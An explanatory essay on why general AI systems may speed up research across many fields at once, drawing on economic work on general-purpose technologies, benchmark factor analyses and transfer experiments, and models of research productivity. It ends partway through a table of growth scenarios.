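# Why general AI speeds up many fields at once, and what that pace means for society

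## Narrow technologies and general intelligence

A general AI system can do cognitive work in many fields without being built for each one. Generality is a matter of degree, and a system can be quite general without matching people at everything. Research is largely cognitive work, so an improvement in such a system may speed up medicine, mathematics and engineering together, whereas an improvement in most technologies mainly helps the field it came from. The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a bold version of this idea in 1959. Economists now study a more modest version, using concepts they developed for electricity and the computer. The idea matters outside science too, because laws, institutions and habits take time to adjust to one new technology and may have to adjust to many within a few years.

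### A better rocket engine and a better AI system

Rocketry is a narrow technology, meaning one whose improvement directly helps one field or a few. Inside its field an advance can matter enormously. The speed a rocket can gain depends on how fast its engine throws out exhaust and on how much of the rocket is propellant:

Δv = v × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the gain in speed, v is the exhaust speed, m₀ is the mass at lift-off and m₁ is the mass left when the propellant is gone. Reaching a low orbit takes roughly 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. An idealised single-stage rocket with an exhaust speed of 3.0 kilometres per second would arrive with about 4.4 per cent of its lift-off mass. With an exhaust speed a tenth higher, it would arrive with about 5.8 per cent, a third more. The tanks and engines weigh much the same, so most of the gain can go to cargo.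 Launches then cost less per kilogram and operators can put up more and heavier satellites, but the same engine can also carry a warhead farther.

A better rocket engine also helps some other fields indirectly, though it doesn't help a mathematician who is stuck on a proof. Ships and phones use satellites to find their position, forecasters use them to watch storms from above, and engineers have reused heat-resistant materials from rocketry in other machines. But satellite navigation also needed atomic clocks precise enough to time a radio signal, and forecasting needed new sensors and computer models that could use their readings. People in those fields had to do their own research before a launch was of much use to them.

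Suppose a company releases a general AI system that reasons more reliably through long problems than its predecessor. On the same day, a mathematician can try it on a proof, a biologist can ask which proteins a new drug might target, and an engineer can have it propose a circuit. Nobody has to build a separate version for each field first, although checking the answers will take longer and a laboratory may have to connect the system to its instruments and data.

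Usage records give some idea of this breadth. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses data from the AI company Anthropic, which matched millions of conversations with its Claude system to job tasks. Computing and mathematical occupations accounted for 37 per cent of the requests, arts and media for 11, education for 9, the natural and social sciences for 6, and architecture and engineering for between 4 and 5. The matching is rough because it divides each task equally among all the occupations that include it. The figures also don't measure how well Claude handled the requests.

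### Electricity, the microscope and hybrid corn

Economists have studied two kinds of technology that affect more fields than a rocket engine does. One is the general-purpose technology, which is used in many sectors, keeps improving, and leads to further inventions in those sectors. Electricity is the standard example. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term and its three features to economics in the 1990s.

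Baily and colleagues compare the light bulb with the dynamo, the machine that turns motion into electric current, to show why the features matter. They look at each invention's effect on productivity growth, the yearly rise in output per hour of work. Electric light helped people see better and have fewer accidents, which raised output per hour as workplaces adopted it. Once every workplace had it, it stopped adding to growth. Suppose productivity otherwise grows at 2 per cent a year and lighting adds 5 per cent in all, spread over a decade. Growth runs at about 2.5 per cent for those ten years and then returns to 2 per cent, though output per hour stays higher than it would have been without lighting.

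The dynamo's effect lasted longer than the light bulb's. Factories had driven their machines with belts from a central source of power, and replacing the belts with wires and motors saved energy. The change also let owners rearrange the factory floor. The new layouts were themselves an invention that raised productivity, though factories took decades to exploit them. Each follow-on invention boosts growth as the light bulb did, and overlapping boosts can keep growth high for a long time. If the core technology also keeps getting better and cheaper, more users adopt it, which leads to more follow-on inventions.

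An invention of a method of invention is a tool or technique that makes researchers more productive. The compound microscope, for example, made a whole class of discoveries possible, including the discovery of microbes. Baily and colleagues also count the telescope, the DNA sequencer, and ways of organising people, such as the scientific society and the corporate laboratory. In their account, such a method can raise the growth rate for a sustained period because it lowers the cost of every later invention that relies on it.

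The phrase goes back to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead in 1925, and the economist Zvi Griliches applied the idea to hybrid corn in 1957. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, quote Griliches's reason: hybrid corn was "a method of breeding superior corn for specific localities". Breeders had gained a procedure that they could repeat for one region after another, which is worth more than a single improved plant. Yet the procedure was no use outside breeding. A technology can therefore transform research in one field without being general-purpose, and the reverse also happens. Bontadini and colleagues set out the combinations in a scheme that they adapted from work by Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern and by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts:

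| | Not general-purpose | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Not a method of invention** | Bessemer converter (a steelmaking furnace), industrial robots | Steam power, electricity, autonomous vehicles |
| **A method of invention** | Hybrid corn | Information and communications technology, deep learning |

Deep learning, the technique behind current AI, trains large networks of simple computing units on data. The scheme's borders are rough. Laboratories run on electricity, so electricity surely helped research to some extent, and the microscope is useful in more sciences than hybrid corn is. But few technologies fall in the bottom right corner, and those that do can speed up growth both by improving production across the economy and by improving the research that leads to later improvements.

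### The case for putting AI in both categories

Baily and his co-authors argue most directly that generative AI belongs in that category. Generative AI produces new text, code, images or other material from patterns in data, and most general AI systems in use are of this kind. Baily, Byrne and colleagues returned to the question in a spring 2026 article, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, which goes through the three features of a general-purpose technology and then the ways AI might help research.

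Of these features, wide use has the most mixed evidence. The US Census Bureau found roughly 17 per cent of firms using some form of AI in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey reported 88 per cent in November 2025. Much of the gap has been attributed to McKinsey's heavy sampling of large corporations. Among US workers, half had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13 per cent used it daily. The evidence of follow-on inventions is better. They include chat interfaces, programming assistants, software that links AI models to robots, and agents, which pursue a goal through many steps on their own.

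Continuing improvement is the easiest feature to document. Better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024. Hardware also got cheaper: a teraflop of computing power (a trillion arithmetic operations per second) on a consumer graphics chip cost about $1,163 in 2007 and about $20 by 2024.

Baily and colleagues look at how AI affects observation, analysis, organisation and communication in research. Generative models can fill in the damaged parts of a telescope image more faithfully than older methods based only on the assumption that nature varies smoothly. They can also find patterns of sentiment or bias in collections of text too large for anyone to read. Simulated copies of physical systems may let researchers run some drug and materials studies with the backing of smaller institutions. AI can draft literature reviews and grant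 applications, but Baily and colleagues leave open whether this saves time once someone has checked and edited the draft.

Some of the paper's indicators prove less than they may seem to. The number of AI-related patents rose by half and has stayed at that level since 2019, but a patent on AI is evidence of research about AI, not of AI helping research. About 60 listed companies a quarter mention AI close to words such as "research" when they talk to investors, but companies can do that without using AI for research. The abstract reports "suggestive evidence" that generative AI falls into both categories, while the conclusion reports "strong evidence" that it has the potential to. Potential is easier to show, so both statements can be right, but the first better describes what the paper has established.

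Earlier digital technologies give reasons for caution about growth. The basic inventions of electronic computing existed by the end of the 1940s, but the surge in productivity that economists credit to information technology came about fifty years later. Earlier digital inventions, including machine learning, already contribute to the current growth rate. If their effect is fading, generative AI has to make up for that loss before it can raise growth.

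Bontadini and colleagues expect a quicker effect because AI improves activities that are already a large part of the economy. A new technology contributes little to national growth while the industry that makes it is tiny, and steam engines took about a century to reach 4 per cent of Britain's output. Software is already at about 4 per cent in some economies, and all production of commercial knowledge, including design and research, is at 10 to 15 per cent. Their central estimate is that AI could add as much as 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. An extra point would be a historic change for an economy growing at 2 per cent, but far less than the century of progress in a decade that some writers on AI consider possible.

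### Good and Bostrom on progress in every field

The more dramatic expectations come from a separate argument about machines that surpass people. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) reasoned that once a machine could design a better machine, people would hand over all the problems of science and technology. Good (1962) predicted an explosive development in science, with medicine making "giant strides every month" and human scientists perhaps playing a lesser role. He also expected harm to society, as the end of disease brought overpopulation and cheap machine labour brought unemployment. He thought the machines would need to offer useful political and economic advice to make up for the problems their existence caused.

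The best-known statement of the argument is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* reproduces the argument but omits this condition.

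Good's argument applies to other intellectual work as well as machine design, including proving theorems and choosing drug targets. It implies that an ultraintelligent machine would speed up the parts of research that consist of thinking, but not necessarily other parts, such as waiting for a patient to recover. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

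In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded that the arrival of advanced AI would accelerate technological progress "in all other fields". He was writing about superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He contrasted it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could only play chess. Bostrom also pointed out, as Good had not, that AI systems are software, so once one exists, another copy costs almost nothing beyond the hardware to run it. Human chemists, by contrast, take decades to raise and educate.

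Both men assume a machine far above human ability. Their reasoning shows what such a machine would lead to, at least for the thinking part of research, but it doesn't establish what a system with uneven abilities would do.

### A weak claim and a strong claim

The economists and the two earlier writers are, in effect, defending different claims. The weaker claim is that AI helps researchers in every field, and the stronger is that it replaces most research labour in every field. One way to compare the claims is by research effort, the combined research work of people and AI, measured as an equivalent number of human researchers.

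In a field with 1,000 researchers, AI that halves the time needed for half of their work would cut the time each project takes by a quarter, giving the field the research effort of about 1,330 people. This gain is valuable but still limited by the number of people in the field. If AI could do a researcher's whole job, running 100,000 copies, each equal to one researcher, would raise the field's effort to that of 101,000 people, and the limit would then be the supply of computers. These figures don't show how much faster discoveries would come, because research also depends on things other than effort.

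There is a lot of evidence that researchers use AI. In the Anthropic data, scientists' share of requests was about seven times their share of employment. Much of that use was probably ordinary office work or programming, because the tasks that Baily and colleagues associate with scientific discovery made up only 0.9 per cent of all requests. When they wrote in 2025, there was much less evidence that AI makes research faster. In the controlled studies they cite, which cover related kinds of work, AI made call-centre staff 14 per cent more productive and helped programmers finish a set task 56 per cent faster. Early versions of their paper also cited a study that reported large gains in materials science. Baily and colleagues withdrew the citation after the study author's institution and prominent researchers questioned whether the work was genuine, and they called for credible evidence to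 replace it. The weak claim is therefore very plausible, but in 2025 the support for it came more from usage data and analogies with other work than from measured discoveries.

Evidence for the strong claim has to come from AI systems that carry whole projects from question to result. Baily and colleagues discuss an early attempt, The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana. Its developers reported that it could write a publishable paper for as little as $15. Independent evaluators found that 42 per cent of its experiments failed because of coding errors and that it mistook established ideas for new ones, though they still called it a leap forward in automating research. The system dates from 2024, so these results are a poor guide to what later systems can do.

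A dispute about the board game Othello is more directly relevant to the strong claim. Researchers trained a model on Othello games without giving it the rules. It could play properly in situations that were not in its training data, and they concluded that it had formed an internal model of the game. Others replied that it had only learned a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of rules of thumb. The answer matters a great deal for the strong claim because, as Baily and colleagues point out, a system without a model of the underlying structure could not state the laws that govern it, and finding such laws is part of the work that AI would have to take over. It hardly matters for the weak claim, since rules of thumb are enough to search a literature or repair an image.

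## Why one improved model gets better in many fields

Both the weak claim and the strong claim assume that a better general AI system is better in many fields at once. Skill gained in one field might carry over to others, so that developers get part of the improvement without working on those other fields. Or developers might work on each field separately and put all the results into one model. Users would notice little difference, but a field that no developer is working on would benefit if skill carries over, and otherwise would mostly have to wait until developers work on it.

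### One network, trained in two stages

Most general AI systems are built on a large language model, a network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, developers have the model predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text and program code. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The collection covers chemistry, contract law, software and nearly everything else people write about, and the model uses the same parameters for all of it. For instance, predicting the next line of a chemistry calculation takes some arithmetic, and that arithmetic also helps with company accounts. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a period when this training,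 on loosely sorted web text, produced models that beat specialised ones at one language task after another.

In the second stage, developers train the model on tasks whose answers a program can check. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem several times, the program marks the attempts, and an algorithm makes the successful ones more likely. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 512 problems in each round of training, with 16 attempts at each. Mathematics suits this method because the problems are well posed and the answer is often a single number or expression, as *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains. Programming suits it too, since a computer can run the code and test whether it works. Developers can also give the model worked solutions to imitate, which is called supervised fine-tuning.

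Training produces a file of parameters, so Bostrom's point about the low cost of copying software applies, and running a copy takes far less computation than training it. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) estimates that the first stage of training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token of text. Writing one token afterwards takes about two per parameter. If the training text ran to 15 trillion tokens, a 1,500-token answer takes about one thirty-billionth of the computation used in that first stage. A model that reasons at length may write twenty times as much before it answers, but the fraction is still tiny. An oncologist can't pass her training on to a structural engineer, but once a developer has paid to train a model, a hospital and an engineering firm can both use it for the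 cost of running it.

### A common factor in test scores

The evidence that models improve in many fields at once comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in exactly the same order. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

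Principal component analysis condenses such a table. The analyst usually rescales each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and then looks for the weighted sum that varies most from model to model:

P = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

Here z₁ to zₖ are a model's rescaled scores on k benchmarks. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give more variance. This sum is the first principal component. The second is whichever sum varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The k columns have a total variance of k, so the variance of P divided by k is the share of all the variation that one number per model can account for. If every pair of benchmarks had the same correlation r, that share would be:

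(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

Twelve unrelated benchmarks would give 8 per cent. Twelve benchmarks with a correlation of 0.79 would give 81 per cent.

Ruan and his co-authors applied the method to 77 models from 21 families, with tests of general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming and other skills. The first component, a weighted average of all the tests, explained nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97 per cent. The second component mostly reflected mathematics and programming, and the third mostly programming.

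Newer data give similar figures. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), Zhu analysed 96 model configurations taken from a public leaderboard in July 2026, each scored on the same twelve benchmarks. The first component explained 79 per cent of the variance in scores. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that need software tools, but even these did not form a separate group under the rule Zhu had set in advance. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a single factor explains almost 70 per cent. Epoch AI found a lower share, about 50 per cent, for benchmarks created in 2023 or later. In tests of people, the first component typically explains 40 to 60 per cent, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

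A single factor can also account for much of the variation in models' scores because the tests are too alike. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75 per cent of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks, and treats this partly as a defect of the benchmarks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the common factor to place models on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A single benchmark can no longer separate the best models once they score near 100 per cent, and older models may have no scores on its harder replacement. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. Google DeepMind funded the paper, as Epoch AI's *Overview* discloses, but Epoch runs the index independently.

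Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how quickly the score rises with capability. A program estimates all three together from the known scores. It rates a benchmark as difficult if only strong models do well on it, and a model as capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 per cent. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39 per cent on WeirdML and 25 per cent on ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59 per cent on WeirdML and 72 per cent on ARC-AGI.

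Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and measures everything else against those two. It leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10 and 90 per cent. These are some of the record-holders in Epoch AI's data from August 2025 to June 2026:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
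| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The intervals of neighbouring models overlap, so it is often unclear from the index which of two successive models is better, but the rise over the whole period is much larger than the uncertainty. The record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The pace for models without such reasoning was 6 points a year. Reasoning models depend heavily on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

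It is harder to tell how much ability a point represents. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same gain in intelligence as going from 115 to 130, because modelling assumptions set the intervals. A single score also doesn't show which fields a model improved in. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own domain. Most of these tests could not even be run on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

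Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as Epoch would expect from a model that scores 160 overall. But Epoch scales these indices to rise at the same pace as the overall index, so they can't show whether mathematics is improving faster than other fields.

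### Correlation without transfer

Suppose one team at an AI company works only on mathematics and another only on law, and neither team's work helps the other's field. Each year's model scores 20 points higher than the last on both a mathematics test and a law test. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, and in a principal component analysis, a single factor would account for all the variation.

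Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so raising that ability makes the model better at all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers work on each ability separately because customers want all of them.

Time alone produces a good deal of correlation between benchmark scores because, as Epoch AI has pointed out, models released years apart differ on almost any task. Zhu tried to remove this effect by subtracting the part of each score that the release date predicts and analysing the rest. The main factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. This change is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Zhu also reports that Ryan Kearns made a similar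 correction for model size on an older leaderboard, which lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

So models of the same age or size probably do differ in overall quality, but transfer needn't be the cause of that either. A company with more computers can train a larger model on more material from every field. Ruan's team found that within each model family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training computation. Krakauer adds that developers train on overlapping collections of text and optimise for benchmarks they know about.

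If developers raise scores by working on each ability separately, their models should be strongest in the areas they prioritize. Epoch found a hint of this in a second, much weaker component. Anthropic's Claude models were at one end of it, better at operating software than their overall level would predict and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on programming by AI agents, and that strength had apparently not made its models exceptional at mathematics. The component is only borderline significant, and Epoch treats it as weak evidence for the contingent world.

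Krakauer reports an apparently larger change. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 per cent after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. However, the later figure is based on only four models, and Zhu's much larger sample from 2026 shows no comparable drop.

### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

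An experiment can get closer to the cause by training a model in one field and testing it in others. Huan and colleagues started from Qwen3-14B-Base, an openly available model with 14 billion parameters that had been through little beyond the first stage of training. They gave one copy reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and had another imitate a stronger model's solutions to the same problems. Some of the scores, in per cent, were:

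| Test | Before | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the model's programming score by 11 points and its science score by 15. Training by imitation improved its mathematics nearly as much but made it worse at programming and following instructions. Some of the gains may have come from learning to work through a question and give an answer in the required form, rather than from better reasoning. On one planning test, both methods raised the score from 11 per cent to more than 65. Huan's team also tested more than 20 existing reasoning models and found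 that most of those that did well at mathematics had not carried their gains over to other domains.

Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with the same Qwen model and one from Google's Gemma family. Training on the same mathematics problems improved both models at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but not its performance on every task.

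Their explanation treats problem-solving as choosing a strategy and carrying it out. Reinforcement learning shifts the model towards strategies that worked on the training problems. Suppose that, before training on mathematics, a model facing a chemistry problem picks strategy A 50 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 20 per cent, and that the training favours B and C. In the extreme case, the model stops using A and keeps B and C in the same ratio. If only B solves the chemistry problem, the chance of choosing it rises from 30 per cent to 30 / (30 + 20), or 60 per cent. If only A solves it, the chance falls from 50 per cent to zero. The same training can therefore improve the model in one field and make it worse in another.

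The solutions fit this account reasonably well. Over 240 questions, Qwen used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question before training and 2.66 after. About one in eight of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the untrained model had not used in 16 attempts at the same question. Those strategies may have been rare before training rather than absent, so they don't prove that training taught the model anything new.

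Other experiments suggest where transfer is strongest. In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) trained five models on worked solutions that shared either a topic or a method with the test problems. For a probability problem that calls for double counting, for example, they compared training on other probability problems with training on combinatorics problems that also use double counting. The shared method helped more in all 40 comparisons. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), performance in mathematics, programming and science improved considerably with training in other domains, probably because the model already knew a lot about those three subjects. Performance on logic puzzles, simulation and work with tables improved mainly with training on the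 same kind of task.

Skills therefore do transfer between fields, but unevenly. The two training comparisons on mathematics used models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and larger models may behave differently. Epoch AI notes that developers are investing heavily in training tasks for particular industries. They would have less reason to do so if practice in mathematics were enough, though Epoch allows that industry-specific training could also transfer well.

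### Uneven ability

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared fields using nine existing benchmarks and a separate estimate for self-driving. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human professional. In software, contest mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, which put computer use about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every 20 months, compared with about every three months for one set of mathematics contest problems.

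These estimates are rough. Many of the benchmarks had no timings from people, so METR had to estimate task lengths, and some horizons lie outside the range of task lengths in the benchmark. The levels are also well out of date. Epoch AI once put the best systems at a little over 40 per cent on OSWorld, a computer-use test on which people scored about 73 per cent and typically needed less than two minutes per task. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 72.6 per cent for its GPT-6 Astra model on a newer version, OSWorld 2.0. The two versions aren't directly comparable and the later figure is the company's own, but computer use has clearly improved.

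AI abilities are still uneven. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it keeps updating, describes them as "jagged" and predicts that time horizons across all economically valuable work will differ by several powers of ten. Meanwhile, the longest software tasks given to AI have become very long. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems work for weeks at a time to rebuild real programs from scratch, some with tens of thousands of lines of code. The best model scored 56 per cent.

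Part of the pattern comes from how easily work can be checked. METR points out that benchmark tasks nearly always cost little to run and score, so developers can easily use reinforcement learning to improve models' performance on them. Progress on benchmarks may therefore overstate progress on ordinary work in the same field. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly leave out. A nurse's bedside judgement, for example, would be hard to score automatically.

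But ease of checking can't explain everything. Computer-use tests are also easy to score, yet models were far behind on them. OSWorld attributes 75 per cent of the failures examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, a weakness that hardly matters in answering mathematics questions.

### What "general" can mean

A language model can attempt tasks in almost any field because the first stage of training gives it some knowledge of almost every subject. Its improvements are less general. They spread best between fields that share methods, and sometimes an improvement in one field makes the model worse in another. Developers can make up for weak transfer by adding data and training tasks for one field after another. Epoch AI doubts that this approach has limits in principle, but if broad progress depends on it, developers would have to pay for every gain.

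How the gains arose may hardly matter to users, because the next release combines the work on programming, mathematics and medicine, but it matters much more for forecasting. If transfer is strong, even fields that developers neglect will keep gaining. If it is weak, the breadth of progress depends on continued investment, and fields with paying customers and answers that are easy to check will probably gain first.

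## How more research effort becomes faster progress

Breadth matters because a single field accounts for only a small part of technological progress. Suppose twenty fields contribute equally to that progress and don't affect one another. A narrow technology that doubles the speed of one field raises total progress by 5 per cent, while a general AI system that doubles the speed of all twenty raises it by 100 per cent. A general system that made each field only 5 per cent faster would still add as much as the narrow technology.

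An AI system that does research work mostly adds to research effort. Doubling that effort usually yields less than double the progress, so research productivity, the progress per unit of effort, falls. The drop is larger the more often researchers duplicate one another's work and the harder discoveries become as knowledge grows.

### The idea production function

Economists describe this relation with an idea production function, in a form that Charles Jones developed in the 1990s:

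growth rate of A = a × L^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of knowledge or technology. Economists usually measure it by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. L is research effort, and a is a constant that sets the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. λ is lower when many people working at the same time duplicate one another's work, for instance when two teams race to the same result and the slower one adds almost nothing. At λ = 0.75, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by 68 per cent, and a hundred times the effort raises it about 32-fold. At λ = 0.4, a hundred times the effort raises it about sixfold.

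The exponent β (beta) represents the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results in several industries, products and firms. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so the average researcher contributed less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

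Bloom's team also estimated β for the whole economy from 1930 to 2015, when research effort grew by about 4.3 per cent a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), which uses these estimates to forecast AI's effects, reports that β is 3.1 if λ is 1 and 2.4 if λ is 0.75. The second value is lower because duplication then accounts for part of the decline in productivity. If β is 2.4, doubling A cuts the growth from a given research effort to about a fifth of its previous rate. Restoring that rate takes about nine times the effort, since the extra researchers also duplicate some work.

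Growth can stay steady only if rising effort exactly offsets rising difficulty. If effort grows at a rate n, that happens when

growth rate of A = λn / β

With n at 4 per cent, λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, technology improves by 1.25 per cent a year. Suppose the world doubled its research effort overnight and then let it keep growing at 4 per cent. Technology growth would jump to 2.1 per cent, fall to about 1.6 per cent after 23 years and gradually return to 1.25 per cent. Productivity would end up 24 per cent higher than without the doubling, but it would be rising no faster. For growth to stay higher, research effort would have to keep growing faster than 4 per cent a year, which is why forecasts about AI depend so much on growth rates.

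### Disputes about the two exponents

Some people dispute that falling research productivity means ideas are harder to find. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists several objections: ideas may be getting cheaper to produce, the measurements may be flawed, or new technologies may be less disruptive without research having become less efficient. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. If so, extra research could produce plenty of inventions with little effect on productivity, because the difficulty would be in getting them to customers.

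Research topics also run out while research as a whole goes on. *The Life Cycle of Ideas* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) sorted 300,000 economics articles from 1950 to 2020 into 90 topics. A typical topic's share of publications rose, peaked and declined, while the total number of publications kept growing. Economists apparently moved on to new topics as old ones lost their appeal, so a decline in one topic may be weak evidence of a decline in the whole field. But article counts don't measure how much each article contributed. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* cites Kapoor and Narayanan, who observe that the number of publications grew by orders of magnitude over the past century while measures of disruption and breakthroughs flattened. An AI system that doubles the number of papers therefore may not double L.

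The evidence on λ comes from human researchers and may not apply to AI. Noahpinion, an economics blog, quotes a finding by Ekerdt and Wu that the expansion of research in the United States lowered the average ability of researchers by 37 to 53 per cent. The most able people tend to become researchers first, so each new wave is a little less able. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the same work for the claim that this decline explains about half of what looks like duplication. The ten-thousandth copy of an AI system is as able as the first, which would put λ closer to 1 for AI. But copies of one model have the same training and may well try the same ideas, which would lower λ.

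### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress within ten years. They define a century of progress as what would occur over a hundred years if research effort kept growing at 4 per cent a year. The ten years begin soon after AI research effort matches human research effort, which they think is likely within two decades of 2025 and possible well within one.

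Their estimate of how fast AI effort grows combines two trends. They estimate that the computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold a year. They also estimate that each unit of computing power does more work over time, so that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers of fixed ability grow 25-fold a year.

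A price comparison partly supports the tenfold figure. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens. By early 2025, a model with a better score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop in less than three years. The comparison may overstate the newer model's ability, because a small model can match an older one on one test without matching it at everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite effective training compute, the computation used in training adjusted for better algorithms. Each year, physical computation in the largest training runs was growing 4.5-fold and algorithms were becoming three times as efficient, so effective compute was growing more than tenfold. They assume running costs fall at about the same rate.

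They consider 25-fold an underestimate because developers can also use the gains to build more capable models. The figure also leaves out improvements made after the first stage of training, which Anthropic informally estimated to add another factor of three a year.

Fast growth in AI research effort makes little difference while the total is small, but AI can go from a minor contributor to the dominant one within a few years. There are about ten million human researchers. If AI supplied the equivalent of 100,000 more, it would add 1 per cent to the world's research effort. If AI effort then grew 25-fold each year, it would add 25 per cent after one year and be more than six times the human total after two.

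For the decade after parity, MacAskill and Moorhouse give a conservative and an aggressive scenario. The figures are multiples per year:

| | Rate in early 2025 | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | 4.5 | no growth | 2 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Computing power for running models | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| AI research effort | at least 25 | 5 | 25 |

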